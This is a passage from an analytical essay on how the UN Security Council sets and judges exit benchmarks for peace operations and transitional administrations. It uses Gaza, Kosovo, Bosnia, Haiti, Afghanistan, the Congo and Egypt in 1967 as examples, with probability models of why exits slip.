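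The Board and the force are authorized until 31 December 2027, subject to further action by the Council, according to the United Nations (2025). But the Board is also to administer Gaza until the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, has "satisfactorily completed its reform program" and can "securely and effectively take back control", as quoted by Newsgd. The deadline and the handover condition may conflict, because nothing guarantees that the Palestinian Authority will qualify by the end of 2027.

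Israeli forces are to withdraw according to milestones tied to Gaza's demilitarisation. The Israeli military, the stabilization force, the guarantors of the ceasefire and the United States must agree on the milestones. Even then, Israel may keep troops along a perimeter until Gaza is "properly secure from any resurgent terror threat", according to the United Nations summary of the vote.

The reform clause does not specify who decides whether it has been met. The Board is the most likely to decide, since it would be giving up the powers, and that gives Washington great influence over the decision. The parties that must agree to the terms of Israel's withdrawal include Israel but no Palestinian body. The perimeter clause is even looser, because a threat can always return and an army that wants to stay can usually find a reason to.

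In July 2026 Hamas and the Board agreed on a fifteen-point plan under which Hamas would give up its weapons in stages as Israeli troops withdrew. Israel did not accept the plan. Its cabinet approved the stabilization force that month but soon suspended the decision. An Israeli official said the plan contradicted secret understandings with Washington, according to Ya Libnan's *Under pressure from U.S., Israel approves Gaza peace force deployment* (2026). Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?* attributed the delay to pressure on Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu from far-right ministers, and both explanations may be true.

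The cabinet again approved a first deployment on 29 November. JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops* reported that the force's commander was ready to receive up to 500 troops near Rafah within sixty days. But Israel still controlled about 65 per cent of Gaza, according to Williams and Hodali's *Israel to allow first batch of international peacekeepers into Gaza*, and had not let the technocratic committee in. Hamas had not begun to hand over its weapons, and the Palestinian Authority still had to complete its reforms.

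Much of the deadlock concerned who should move first. Netanyahu wanted Hamas to disarm completely before Israel began to withdraw, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel approves pilot deployment of international force in Gaza*. Under the fifteen-point plan, disarmament would begin only after a two-week ceasefire, which Israel had refused. Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's high representative for Gaza, told the Council on 30 November that nobody could credibly claim "that compliance cannot be measured", according to JNS's *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments, Kushner says* (2026). He may be right about each separate obligation, but measuring compliance does not help much when each side makes its own compliance conditional on the other's.

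The Board's main threat was to leave. Arab News reported that on 24 November Mladenov warned Netanyahu that the Board would hand back its mandate if Israel did not keep its ceasefire commitments. Like the threat to withdraw from Abyei, this could work only on someone who wanted the outsiders to stay. Some of Netanyahu's allies wanted to annex Gaza and would have welcomed the Board's departure, so the threat probably depended on Netanyahu's fear of a quarrel with Trump.

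### When nobody decides

The three sets of criteria differ most in what happens if the judges never reach a decision.

| | Kosovo, 2002–2005 | Bosnia, since 2008 | Gaza, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the criteria | UNMIK, with the Council's support | the Steering Board | the Council, from an American plan |
| Who judges | UNMIK, then a UN envoy | the Steering Board | probably the Board of Peace on reform; Israel, the US and others on withdrawal |
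| Who may gain from failure | Serbia | Serb leaders who want a weak state; parties that want the office to stay | Israeli opponents of withdrawal; Hamas, if it keeps its weapons |
| If nobody decides | UNMIK keeps its powers | the High Representative keeps his | UN authority lapses after 2027, but Israeli troops can stay |

In Kosovo and Bosnia, the administrator stayed in place if nobody acted. Russia and China tried to change this for Bosnia in July 2021 with a draft Security Council resolution that would have closed the High Representative's office within a year, but no other member voted for it. Inaction had the same effect on a smaller scale when no successor to Schmidt was chosen and the acting High Representative carried on.

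In Gaza, foreign rule loses its legal authority unless the Council renews it. This default looks better for the governed, but the Israeli army did not enter Gaza under Resolution 2803 and will not have to leave when the authorisation lapses. If the Council does nothing and the Palestinian Authority has not qualified, Gaza will have no recognised administration, and Israeli soldiers will keep the territory they hold that day. An end date protects people from an administrator only if an acceptable successor is bound to take over on that date, whether or not it is ready, as Croatia was in Eastern Slavonia. Gaza does not yet have such a successor.

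It also helps to have someone other than the administrators judge progress, though perhaps less than one might expect. Eide did not run Kosovo, so he could be more candid about the standards policy than the people managing it. But he could not make the parties agree on what should follow, and Russia later blocked Ahtisaari's plan for supervised independence.

Kosovo declared independence without the UN Security Council's approval in February 2008 and accepted an International Civilian Office, which could annul laws that violated Ahtisaari's plan. The office answered to a group of Western and other governments that recognised Kosovo and wanted the supervision to end in success. These governments did not need Russia's vote to end the supervision, and they did so in September 2012 after judging that Kosovo had substantially carried out the plan. Kosovo's government still had little authority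 in the Serb-majority north.

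## Measuring progress: outputs and outcomes

The governments that ended Kosovo's supervision in 2012 could easily check whether its parliament had passed the laws in Ahtisaari's plan. It was harder to judge how far people followed those laws, especially in the north. Most benchmarks have this problem, because what is easy to verify is usually only an indirect measure of the peace the Security Council hopes to leave behind.

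### From money spent to lasting order

Suppose a mission spends $10 million on a police academy, which trains 500 officers. Killings in the capital then fall from 400 a year to 300, and the city is still orderly five years after the mission leaves. *Monitoring Peace Consolidation* (2010), the United Nations' guide to benchmarking, would class the money as an input and the trained officers as an output, which is what a mission delivers. The fall in killings is an outcome, the change the mission hoped its outputs would cause, and lasting order is the long-term impact.

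| Step | What someone can count | What the mission controls |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | dollars, instructors and vehicles, from the mission's own accounts | nearly everything, once the money arrives |
| Officers trained | graduates, course hours, equipment issued | most of it, though the government may choose the recruits |
| Fewer killings | police reports and hospital records, both incomplete | a part, alongside gangs, courts and politicians |
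| Lasting order | very little until years after the mission leaves | hardly anything |

According to the United Nations guide, an outcome is hard to trace to one activity because it also depends on the mission's other work, other organisations' work, and events that no strategy controls. The guide therefore advises planners to measure change in the country as a whole, without necessarily trying to prove what caused it.

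That advice is only partly right for a decision about leaving. If killings fell because two gangs made a truce, the city is as safe that year as if the academy had caused the drop. But the Council also needs to know whether killings will stay low, which depends on why they fell.

### How to build a benchmark

A usable benchmark for the police might be that hospital-recorded killings fall from 400 in the year before the mission arrived to 250 in its fourth year. The number of killings is the indicator, 400 is the baseline, 250 is the target and the hospital records are the data source. Nobody can tell whether 250 is an achievement without the baseline. If the two sides have not agreed on a data source, the government can cite police figures while its opponents cite figures from the morgue.

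The choice of reference point affects how good the result looks. In the guide's example, a country's child mortality rate falls from 204 per 1,000 in 1995 to 117 in 2008, and the benchmark is 92, the average for peaceful countries in the region. The rate has fallen by 43 per cent from the baseline, but the country has covered 78 per cent of the distance to the benchmark. The guide gives the fall as 57 per cent, which is the share of the original rate that remained.

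The United Nations recommended between four and twelve benchmarks for a country, each with several indicators that planners can check against one another. They might pair the size of the police force with the growth of criminal networks, or with public opinion of the police. They might also compare what national forces achieve alone with what they achieve alongside foreign forces. This comparison is the most useful for planning an exit because it comes closest to showing how the country would manage without the mission.

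According to the guide, planners should also look for existing data before paying for new surveys. This saves money, but it can lead them to choose a benchmark only because data for it already exist.

The 2010 guide covers conditions in the country and leaves the mission's performance to other systems. In 2018 the UN began introducing the Comprehensive Planning and Performance Assessment System, which is meant to connect the two. A mission's staff identify the people and institutions they want to influence, state what change they expect each output to produce, and review at intervals whether the change is happening. If 500 officers have graduated and residents still won't report crimes to them, staff are supposed to notice and change the mission's plan.

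### Why neither kind of measure is enough

A mission can train 500 officers as promised, but they may go unpaid or work for the gangs. If the Council ties withdrawal to outputs like this, the mission can finish on schedule without showing that the country is any safer. The mission cannot guarantee outcomes such as fewer killings, so making withdrawal depend on them may leave it waiting for politicians and armed groups over whom it has little influence.

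A sensible compromise is to judge the mission's staff by their outputs and the country's readiness by its outcomes. This is fairer to the staff, but it doesn't help the country achieve those outcomes any sooner.

Targets can also make the figures they use less informative. In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. A police chief who must show fewer killings can meet the target by recording some as accidents instead of preventing them. An academy that must produce 500 graduates by June can do so by shortening the course.

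Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews described a more general version of this problem in *Looking Like a State* (2013). They argued that governments which depend on outside support can keep it by copying the visible form of successful institutions, such as an anti-corruption commission or a modern procurement law, without acquiring the ability to do the job. They called this "isomorphic mimicry", after harmless snakes that have the markings of venomous ones. Officials may sincerely believe in the new commission, and donors can see and count it.

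Their argument explains why a country can meet nearly all of a long list of benchmarks while its institutions barely work. Formal structures still matter, because a police force needs a legal basis and a payroll before it can do much else.

### What a pass is worth

The UN can learn much less from a country passing a benchmark than from one failing it. Suppose there are 100 countries from which the UN might withdraw, and peace would last in 50 of them, but nobody knows which. The UN uses one indicator, perhaps a year with few killings. Of the 50 countries with a durable peace, 45 pass. So do 25 of the 50 fragile ones, where peacekeepers may be suppressing the violence. Peace would therefore last in 45 of the 70 countries that pass (64%), but would not last in 25 of the 30 that fail (83%).

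| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace would last | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Peace would not last | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 70 countries that pass the test, 45 (64%) have a durable peace, compared with 5 of the 30 that fail (17%). Failing is therefore a good reason to wait, but passing raises the chance of a durable peace only from 50% to 64%.

The administrator in the previous section who wanted to be 90% sure before leaving would need an indicator that only 10% of fragile countries would pass. Adding a second indicator with the original pass rates would make the administrator 76% sure if a country passed both, but only if the two indicators' errors were independent. If the peacekeepers' presence makes a fragile country look good on both, the second indicator adds little.

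Pressure to meet the target makes a pass less informative. If fragile governments learn what the UN is looking for and 80% of them pass, the chance that a passing country is stable falls to 53%. An output such as 500 trained officers could be even less informative. If fragile and stable countries deliver it equally often, a pass doesn't help distinguish between them.

A 50% starting chance of durable peace may also be too generous, since Day found that most conflicts of the period restarted within five years. If peace were durable in 40 of every 100 countries, a country that passed the original test would have a 55% chance of durable peace.

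### Haiti, 2017 to 2019

In October 2017 the Council replaced its peacekeeping force in Haiti with a smaller mission of police and civilians, the UN Mission for Justice Support in Haiti (MINUJUSTH), which had two years to finish the work. Forti and Connolly's *Pivoting from Crisis to Development* (2019) attributed the two-year limit partly to compromises among Council members and calculated that the mission would spend half its time starting up or closing down.

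MINUJUSTH had an unusually detailed exit plan, with 11 benchmarks and 46 indicators, most of which had a numerical target and a due date. The Secretary-General's final report on the mission, issued six days before it closed (United Nations, 2019), rated 15 indicators as on track, 13 as behind but improving, and 17 as off track or having made no progress. The remaining indicator was not due for an update.

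| Indicator | Target | Position in September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Women and young people at risk who cooperated with community policing | 500 a year | 7,216 in four months |
| New cases that prosecutors in the capital handled immediately | 800 | 1,382 |
| Police officers per 1,000 people | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| Police security operations without UN support | 100% | 88.5% |
| Prisons certified to run without full-time foreign help | 9 | 4 |
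| Homicide victims per 100,000 people | 9.3 or fewer | 8.25 |
| Gang incidents in three areas of the capital | 18 or fewer | 50 |
| New electoral law | in force | no progress |

Haiti also met targets for inspecting courts, reporting to international human rights bodies and investigating complaints against the police. But prosecutors had brought charges in only about 16 per cent of the cases investigated, although the plan required charges in every confirmed case of a crime or human rights violation by the police. Parliament had passed a law on legal aid but not the new criminal code, the code of criminal procedure or the laws on prisons and the police.

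The homicide result is the oddest. The rate was below its ceiling, yet police had recorded 698 homicides by 8 October, 17 per cent more than in the same period of 2018. The number of recorded victims had also dropped suddenly in August and September, from about 22 a week to 8 a week. The United Nations acknowledged that the police might have changed how they collected the data.

The figures on sexual violence were ambiguous in another way. The plan's target was for police to investigate at least 275 cases, as a sign of greater capacity, and they had investigated 190. Fewer cases could mean less violence, less trust in the police or less police work. Under the benchmarks for the next UN office in Haiti, reports of such violence were supposed to fall and the number of cases processed was supposed to rise. This pair of measures is better, but reports would also fall if victims stopped going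 to the police.

Outputs and outcomes for the police force moved in opposite directions. Haiti had added 2,370 officers since 2017, bringing the total to 15,404. But gangs were spreading, 34 officers had been killed in less than nine months, and the force was short of ammunition and armoured vehicles. Its five-year development plan was officially 34.5 per cent implemented, although only two of its 133 priority actions were complete.

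Adding up the indicators for Haiti would also have given three failures on elections no more weight than three successes in filing human rights reports. None of the election indicators had shown any progress, and the terms of most members of parliament were due to expire in January 2020. The UN's benchmarking guide allows planners to give some results more weight than others, and the elections should have counted for more.

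*Managing Peace Operations* (Chen 2025) argues that UN bodies often censor themselves about their own shortcomings, so the final report deserves credit for its bluntness. Being blunt may have been easier because many of the failures were parliament's. The Council had been warned when it closed the mission, as scheduled, on 15 October 2019.

A small political office took over from MINUJUSTH, with six new benchmarks but no targets yet agreed with the government. Parliament ceased to function in January 2020, and gunmen assassinated President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021. Gangs later seized most of the capital, and in October 2023 the Council authorised a new foreign force led by Kenya. The United Nations (2022) stressed that the handover had kept UN operations running through the unrest. This is true, but it describes the UN's outputs rather than outcomes in Haiti. A longer mission would probably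 not have prevented the collapse, since the crisis was largely political and MINUJUSTH had little influence over Haiti's politicians.

### Counting Afghanistan's soldiers

In Afghanistan, where US departure dates depended on Afghan forces taking over the fighting, even the output figures were unreliable. The United States provided nearly $90 billion for those forces, but SIGAR concluded that nobody could give a definitive figure for their strength. Some commanders listed nonexistent "ghost" soldiers and collected their pay. More than $300 million a year went on salaries for ghost personnel, according to a SIGAR report that Banerjee summarised after the Taliban victory.

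The Washington Times (2019) reported that the official strength of Afghan forces fell to 272,465 in 2019, from 314,242 a year earlier. Much of the drop came from a change in counting. Military.com's *Afghanistan Loses 42,000 Troops in Crackdown on 'Ghost Soldiers'* (2019) explained that the total now included only people whose identities had been confirmed by biometric checks, such as fingerprints. Earlier totals had relied on the numbers field commanders reported. The lower figure was therefore partly a sign of better records.

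The new payroll did not solve the problem. SIGAR and other auditors found that its controls could not keep out fictitious records. SIGAR also found that the American-led command had paid more than $191.9 million in salaries calculated outside the system. Some of that money may well have gone to real soldiers, but no one could confirm this from the payroll.

Jonathan Schroden, a military analyst, estimated that about 96,000 military personnel and 83,000 police actually turned up each day, according to Task & Purpose. The total of 179,000 was roughly 60 per cent of the official figure of about 300,000. The force was still large, so ghost soldiers alone do not explain why it lost.

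The United States also rated how well Afghan units performed. SIGAR found that since 2005 the military had mainly measured inputs and outputs, which hid poor leadership and corruption. During the US troop surge, the Pentagon changed its method five times, so nobody could follow a unit's progress over the whole period. The highest rating any unit received during the handover of security was "independent with advisors", although the goal was a force that needed no advisers.

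Better outcome measures might not have helped much. American troops often led operations, or supplied the aircraft, intelligence and medical evacuation, because Washington needed battlefield success before it could withdraw. An Afghan unit could therefore achieve the desired outcome, holding its district, without showing that it could do so alone. The closest thing to a fair test would have been to withhold American support from some units for several months, which would have led to deaths and lost territory.

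The Afghan army fits the argument of Pritchett and his colleagues well. SIGAR described it as a "mirror image" of American forces, with a corps of professional sergeants that had no basis in Afghan military history. The police also had instructors and courses, but David Petraeus, who had commanded the international force, dismissed the training as "just daycare". SIGAR wrote in its final account that the United States had rarely monitored its programmes enough to understand what they achieved.

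### Asking residents

Surveys can show some of what official figures leave out. Police statistics include only the crimes people report, and people who fear the police report fewer of them. Counts of graduates or vehicles don't measure corruption, but a 2016 Asia Foundation survey, which SIGAR cited, found that 48 per cent of Afghans who had dealt with the police had encountered some form of it, compared with 38 per cent for the army.

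A reviewer on a University of St Andrews website, mdak1 (2022), complained that none of the three main approaches in the UN's benchmarking guide starts from surveys or focus groups with local people. This is a fair criticism of how the guide chooses benchmarks, though the guide does recommend public opinion as an indicator. The reviewer preferred the approach of Everyday Peace Indicators, a research project that asks communities which signs they use to judge whether they are safe. Residents may care less about the number of patrols than about whether they can walk home after dark. However, each village may choose different signs, which makes it hard for the Council to compare them.

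A benchmark based on a survey can be assessed only if the survey is carried out. Haiti's exit plan required 88 per cent of the population to be satisfied with how the police were reducing crime. Five months after the target was due, and a month before the mission closed, the United Nations could report only that recruitment had begun for a consultant to give training on a survey.

Even a well-run survey can be misleading. Interviewers may be unable to reach the most dangerous districts, and people who live under an armed group may not tell a stranger what they think of it. Opinion can also shift with recent news. The arrest of a notorious gang leader in July 2019 made Haitians feel safer, according to the UN, although recorded homicides were rising that year.

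An average can also hide the people most at risk. If a minority makes up 10 per cent of the population and all its members fear the police, while 98 per cent of the majority is satisfied, overall satisfaction is 88 per cent. That would have met Haiti's target exactly, but in a place like Kosovo the police could have reached it while Serbs were afraid to call them.

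## Why exits tied to benchmarks slip

Exits tied to benchmarks tend to slip, meaning that the mission stays past the date by which its planners expected the conditions to be met. Better surveys would give the Security Council a more accurate picture of the country, but they would not make the mission leave any sooner. There are several explanations for the delays, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

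### Conditions that depend on other people

As in Eastern Slavonia and Abyei, many benchmarks depend on people the mission does not control, so it cannot meet them sooner by working harder. The UN mission in Western Sahara, for example, is supposed to deliver a political process that Day considers almost entirely beyond the UN's influence.

The UN mission in Liberia tried to address this by dividing its benchmarks into two groups. The "core" benchmarks measured progress on the mandate and towards fully operational security forces funded mostly by Liberia. The "contextual" ones covered problems that could restart the war, such as a weak economy and poor infrastructure. The division is sensible, but even the core benchmarks depended on others, since the mission did not decide how much Liberia spent on its army. The Council has also never explicitly required a mission to meet all its core benchmarks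 before leaving, so it is unclear how much the label matters.

In Côte d'Ivoire, one indicator was the deployment of the national police. If the police failed to deploy, nobody could say whether the mission or the government had fallen short. One Council member told Day that every benchmark was crucial to a successful exit but that "most of them will be unfinished when the mission leaves".

### Benchmarks that are vague or keep growing

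One benchmark for South Sudan refers to the government's "capacity to prevent, mitigate and resolve conflicts effectively". The UN can count large-scale clashes there, but no particular number would show that the government had acquired this capacity. A resolution on the Central African Republic, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on 12 November 2026, has a similar weakness. It calls for a "gradual, sequenced, conditions-based, action-driven and result-oriented" transfer of some of the mission's tasks, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026), but none of these terms specifies how much progress is enough. The same resolution cut the troop ceiling by 2,046, to 12,000, so the Council can shrink a mission without defining sufficient progress.

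Vague benchmarks prolong a mission that stays by default, but they make it easier to close one that has an end date. In 2017 diplomats considered the benchmarks for replacing Haiti's peacekeeping force "vague, difficult to measure, and unrealistic", as Forti and Connolly report, but the Council accepted them to stay on schedule. It also let the mission in Côte d'Ivoire close without holding the government to every benchmark.

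Benchmarks also tend to multiply, as they did under Bosnia's rule-of-law objective. This can happen without bad faith, because the longer foreign officials work in a country, the more problems they find, and few will want to leave a serious one off the list.

### Who gains from a longer mission

A government has a reason to delay meeting its benchmarks if it expects to lose a great deal of outside support when the mission closes. Liberia received nearly $10 billion in aid from other governments while the UN mission was there, and member states paid about $7.5 billion for the mission itself. According to Day, much of this support disappeared as the mission left.

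There is little evidence that leaders often act on that reason, and several governments have wanted a mission to leave sooner than the Council did. Somalia's government asked in May 2024 for its UN political mission to close abruptly, then accepted a two-year timetable. *Thematic evaluation on the contribution of transitions of United Nations peace operations* (2026), by the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), attributes the change partly to a better understanding of what the transition would involve, which looks more like caution than an attempt to profit from the mission's presence.

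Leaders may benefit more often from the lack of a reform than from the mission's presence. A minister who sells police jobs would lose money if the police became honest, whether or not peacekeepers were in the country. He can therefore delay progress on a benchmark for years even if he wants the UN to leave.

UN staff have little reason to plan for a mission's closure, since it usually ends their jobs. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services listed weak incentives among the barriers to early planning, along with small planning units and a fear of signalling that the UN was leaving soon. It surveyed planners in seven places with active missions, and those in three reported no early planning. In Guinea-Bissau, interviews and documents pointed to delays in carrying out the transition and to staff resistance to closure.

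Headquarters can be just as hesitant. Security Council Report notes that UN officials worry that talking about a transition will send the wrong signal. Somalia's government repeatedly raised the subject in the Council from 2022 to 2024. Staff told OIOS that headquarters had discouraged high-level talks about a transition with the government, though some headquarters officials said they had only advised caution. People inside the UN described the government's formal request as unexpected.

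Most of this evidence points more to poor preparation than to late departure. For example, the mission in Liberia finished its transition strategy only a month before it closed. Staff interests can also distort reports in the opposite direction. Day warns that a mission with a departure date may feel compelled to report more progress than its own assessments support.

### The blame for leaving early

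Like an administrator that judges its own exit, officials who fear blame tend to favour staying, because a war after a withdrawal is easier to see than the harm done by an unnecessary year of peacekeeping. East Timor's crisis of 2006 is still a standard warning against leaving too soon. The Central African Republic has its own experience of early withdrawal, and in November 2026 its ambassador told the Council that he hoped for a successful transition and "not one of a Mission that left too early", according to Africanews' *UN security council extends Central African Republic peacekeeping mission until 2027* (2026).

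In Darfur, in western Sudan, the Council had planned to withdraw a joint UN and African Union force by June 2020. After a military coup in April 2019, it paused the troop withdrawal without necessarily changing the final date. Some experts Day interviewed saw the pause as a useful compromise, while others thought it merely postponed an argument. The pause let Council members avoid responsibility for either a hurried exit or an open-ended stay.

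It is hard to prove that officials vote out of fear of blame, because officials who are simply careful would vote the same way. Fear of blame also has less effect on governments that are tired of a mission. Several experts told Day that the permanent members' view of Haiti in 2019 was "we have spent enough".

### Requiring everything at once

Exits can slip even if everyone involved is honest and competent. Suppose a mission has eight conditions for leaving, and at each annual review every condition has an 80% chance of being in place, independently of the others. The official responsible for each condition can truthfully report that it will probably be in place, but the chance that all eight are in place at the same review is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If the odds stay the same and each year is independent of the last, the mission will wait about six years on average, and there is a 40% chance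 that it will still be there after five reviews.

| Rule for leaving | Chance of passing a given review |
|---|---|
| All eight conditions, independent | 17% |
| All eight, partly moving together | 50% |
| All eight, always moving together | 80% |
| Any seven of the eight | 50% |
| Any six of the eight | 80% |
| Four named conditions only, independent | 41% |

Conditions in a real country usually move together, because a ceasefire helps the police, the courts and the economy. For the second row of the table, suppose that three years in four are good, and that each condition has a 95% chance of holding in a good year and a 35% chance in a bad one. The average for each condition is still 80%, but the chance that all eight hold rises to 50%. However, one shock can also undo all of them at once.

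Requiring only some of the conditions helps as much, but it matters which ones the Council gives up. A mission allowed to leave after meeting any six of eight conditions could leave without a working police force or a ceasefire. Requiring four specific, essential conditions is safer, though it raises the chance of exit less.

The Council could also count a condition as permanently met once it has held at a single review. The chance of having met all eight by the second review would then be 72%, and by the third 94%. This rule is reasonable for an election or a new law, but a poor one for security, which can collapse within a few months.

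In practice the Council rarely insists that every benchmark be met. OIOS concluded that missions seldom leave with their political, security and institutional benchmarks fully achieved. Requiring every benchmark delays exit most when members want to leave responsibly and take the list literally.

### The Congo, 2010 to 2026

UN peacekeepers went to the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1999, during a war that drew in several of its neighbours. By 2010 President Joseph Kabila wanted them to leave. In May of that year the Council adopted Resolution 1925, which renamed the mission MONUSCO and made future changes to it depend on the situation on the ground and three objectives:

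- military operations in the east had to end, with a much smaller threat from armed groups
- the government needed security forces that could protect the population and take over from the UN
- the state had to establish its police, courts and administration in areas that armed groups had lost

None of these objectives mentioned Rwanda, whose army had repeatedly intervened in eastern Congo. In November 2012 the M23, a rebel group that UN investigators said Rwanda was supporting, captured Goma, the capital of North Kivu province. The Council responded in 2013 by giving MONUSCO, which was supposed to be preparing to leave, the new and more demanding job of attacking armed groups, and a brigade to do it. The brigade helped the Congolese army defeat the M23 in November 2013, but dozens of other groups remained.

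A strategic review in 2014 led to a modest cut in troops, and in 2015 the Council asked the mission and the government to agree on an exit strategy. According to Day, the mission proposed to withdraw in stages as security, politics and human rights improved, but the government refused to discuss anything except the threat from the main armed groups. The government also thought it absurd for the UN to "hand over" responsibilities that the Congolese state had never given up. The talks failed and left the two sides trusting each other less. Kabila's final term was due to end in December 2016 and he stayed in office for two more years, so he had an obvious reason to keep political conditions out of the exit strategy.

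Another review in 2017 focused on elections and the protection of civilians. In 2019, after Félix Tshisekedi had succeeded Kabila, an independent review proposed a transition over about three years and sorted its benchmarks into core ones, contextual ones and "red lines". Day worried that the proposal relied too heavily on a fragile government to deliver ambitious reforms, and that so many types of benchmark would confuse the Council.

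The mission and the government agreed on a transition plan in September 2021. It had eighteen benchmarks and provided for withdrawal one province at a time, starting with the safer ones. The three objectives of 2010 were very broad, so the two lists are not strictly comparable. But if each item had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all of them would be 51% for three items and less than 2% for eighteen.

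MONUSCO left the Kasai region in 2021 and Tanganyika province in 2022. By then the M23 had begun fighting again. Many Congolese were angry that thousands of peacekeepers had not stopped it, and dozens of people died in protests against the mission in July 2022. In November 2023, a month before a presidential election, the government and the mission agreed on an accelerated withdrawal, starting in South Kivu and continuing in North Kivu and Ituri, the other two eastern provinces where the mission still operated. The Council endorsed the plan in December, although the country was further from meeting the security benchmarks than in 2021.

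MONUSCO left South Kivu in June 2024. The government had committed $30 million from the national budget to the province's transition, which OIOS cites in its evaluation as an example of a government acting on its agreement with the UN. Later in the evaluation, OIOS reports that government funding commitments in South Kivu "did not materialize", without saying how much of the $30 million was missing. A benchmark that required only a government pledge of money would have been met.

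The UN did not do much better. The mission had found $10 million for the transition in its own budget, but UN funding arrived late. Headquarters approved a small team to stay in the province for a year, but the remaining UN agencies could not use its staff because of incompatible administrative rules.

The next stage never began. In July 2024 the Congolese foreign minister said there was no timetable for leaving North Kivu while Rwandan troops were there. The M23 captured Goma in January 2025 and Bukavu, the capital of South Kivu, in February. Peacekeepers were still based in Goma, and one of them rescued twelve badly wounded Congolese soldiers during the battle, according to MONUSCO (2026). Their presence did not stop the M23 from taking the city, so keeping peacekeepers in South Kivu would probably not have saved Bukavu either, though it might have given civilians some warning and protection.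 Armed groups had already become more active in some places where MONUSCO closed bases before 2020.

On 10 December 2025 the M23 also took Uvira, a town in South Kivu near the border with Burundi. The United States said 5,000 to 7,000 Rwandan soldiers were fighting alongside the group, according to Security Council Report's *Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2025). Nine days later the Council renewed MONUSCO's mandate for a year and left the troop ceiling at 11,500. Many members, including the United States, wanted the mission to return to South Kivu to help monitor a ceasefire, but China and Russia were wary. Under the compromise, the mission could operate there only for that purpose, and only when it judged the situation allowed.

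In February 2026 the Secretary-General set out the conditions for a monitoring role, but China and Russia argued that these had not yet been met, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Conditions once meant to govern the mission's departure were now delaying its return. The M23 reportedly left Uvira in May but still controlled Goma and Bukavu.

allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) reported that by September MONUSCO was providing transport and supplies for a first ceasefire verification mission. Its mandate runs until 20 December 2026, and by then the Council has to decide which tasks to keep, how much to spend on them and how fast to continue the withdrawal. It faced much the same questions in 2010.

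### Were the delays justified?

A simpler explanation for slippage is that the conditions for exit had not been met and the Council was right to wait. This is largely true of the individual renewals in the Congo. Armed groups were a serious threat throughout, and a full withdrawal at any of these renewals would have contradicted the 2010 objectives. MONUSCO also sensibly left quieter provinces first.

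But the 2023 agreement sped up the withdrawal while the M23 was gaining ground, which sound judgement does not explain. The government's wishes, and the public anger behind them, explain it better. Conditions mattered again in 2024, when the same government decided it could not yet do without the peacekeepers in North Kivu.

It also doesn't explain why the original plans were so often too optimistic. If planners made honest mistakes in both directions, some missions would meet their benchmarks early. Sierra Leone needed an extra year, Bosnia's High Representative is still in office, and Haiti's mission closed on time with most of its indicators behind schedule. This may be partly because the UN sends missions to the hardest places, but planners know that when they write the benchmarks and could allow for it.

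Unmet conditions also do not show that staying is worthwhile. After sixteen years, they are some evidence that MONUSCO cannot bring those conditions about, especially while Rwanda supports the M23. Any benefit of staying also has to be weighed against the deaths of the mission's personnel, which numbered 311 from all causes between 2010 and September 2026. The best argument for keeping MONUSCO is that it protects some civilians whom nobody else would protect, which could be true even if the Congo never meets a benchmark. A Council that kept the mission for that reason would ask each year how many people it had protected, how many of its personnel had died and how much money it had spent, and would not need to claim that an exit was getting closer.

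## When the host state withdraws its consent

The Security Council can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of keeping MONUSCO only while the Congolese government lets the mission stay. In 2023 that government pressed for a faster withdrawal and then changed its mind. Mali's government demanded that the UN mission there withdraw the same year and did not relent, so a force of nearly 15,000 had six months to leave while the country was at war.

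### What the law allows and what a mission needs

The UN may sometimes act lawfully without the host government's consent, but a peacekeeping mission can rarely do its work without it.

The UN Charter forbids the organisation to intervene in a state's domestic affairs, except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. If the Security Council finds a threat to international peace, it can therefore authorise a force that the local government opposes. Many peacekeeping mandates, including the one for Mali, cite Chapter VII, usually to let peacekeepers use force for particular tasks such as protecting civilians. The mission as a whole still depends on the host state's consent.

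The Council has mostly left action against a government's will to coalitions, such as the one that bombed Libya in 2011. In August 2006 it approved up to 17,300 UN troops for Darfur and invited Sudan to consent. Sudan refused, and the force never deployed. In 2007 Sudan agreed to a joint force with the African Union, which then deployed.

A mission needs the host government's help every day to clear its flights, let its fuel through customs and issue its visas. The countries that supply its soldiers agreed to keep a peace, and most would withdraw them rather than let them fight the host's army.

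### Egypt, 1967

The General Assembly created the first UN Emergency Force in November 1956, after Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt. The Assembly cannot impose a force on a state, so the troops waited in Naples until Egypt agreed to let them in.

Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld tried to limit Egypt's freedom to withdraw its consent to the UN Emergency Force, as he described in a private memorandum reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF): Memo on UNEF in Sinai* (1957). He argued that Egypt had accepted the force's task and could not fairly send it away before the task was done. President Gamal Abdel Nasser resisted for seven hours, and Hammarskjöld threatened three times to propose pulling the troops out at once. In the text they agreed, Egypt promised to be guided "in good faith" by the Assembly's resolution, and the UN declared itself willing to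 keep the force there "until its task is completed".

That phrase was an early exit criterion and, as is usual with such criteria, it did not specify who would decide whether it had been met. Hammarskjöld thought the Assembly would decide whether the task was complete. Ten days later, Egypt's foreign minister told the Assembly that a fire brigade cannot put out a fire and then claim the right to stay in the house.

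On 16 May 1967 an Egyptian general told the force's commander to remove his troops from the border. U Thant, by then Secretary-General, replied that such a request had to come from the government and be addressed to him. The government's request came at noon on 18 May, and he agreed that evening. On 22 May Nasser announced a blockade of the Strait of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. War broke out on 5 June with most of the force still waiting to leave, and the fighting killed 15 of its members.

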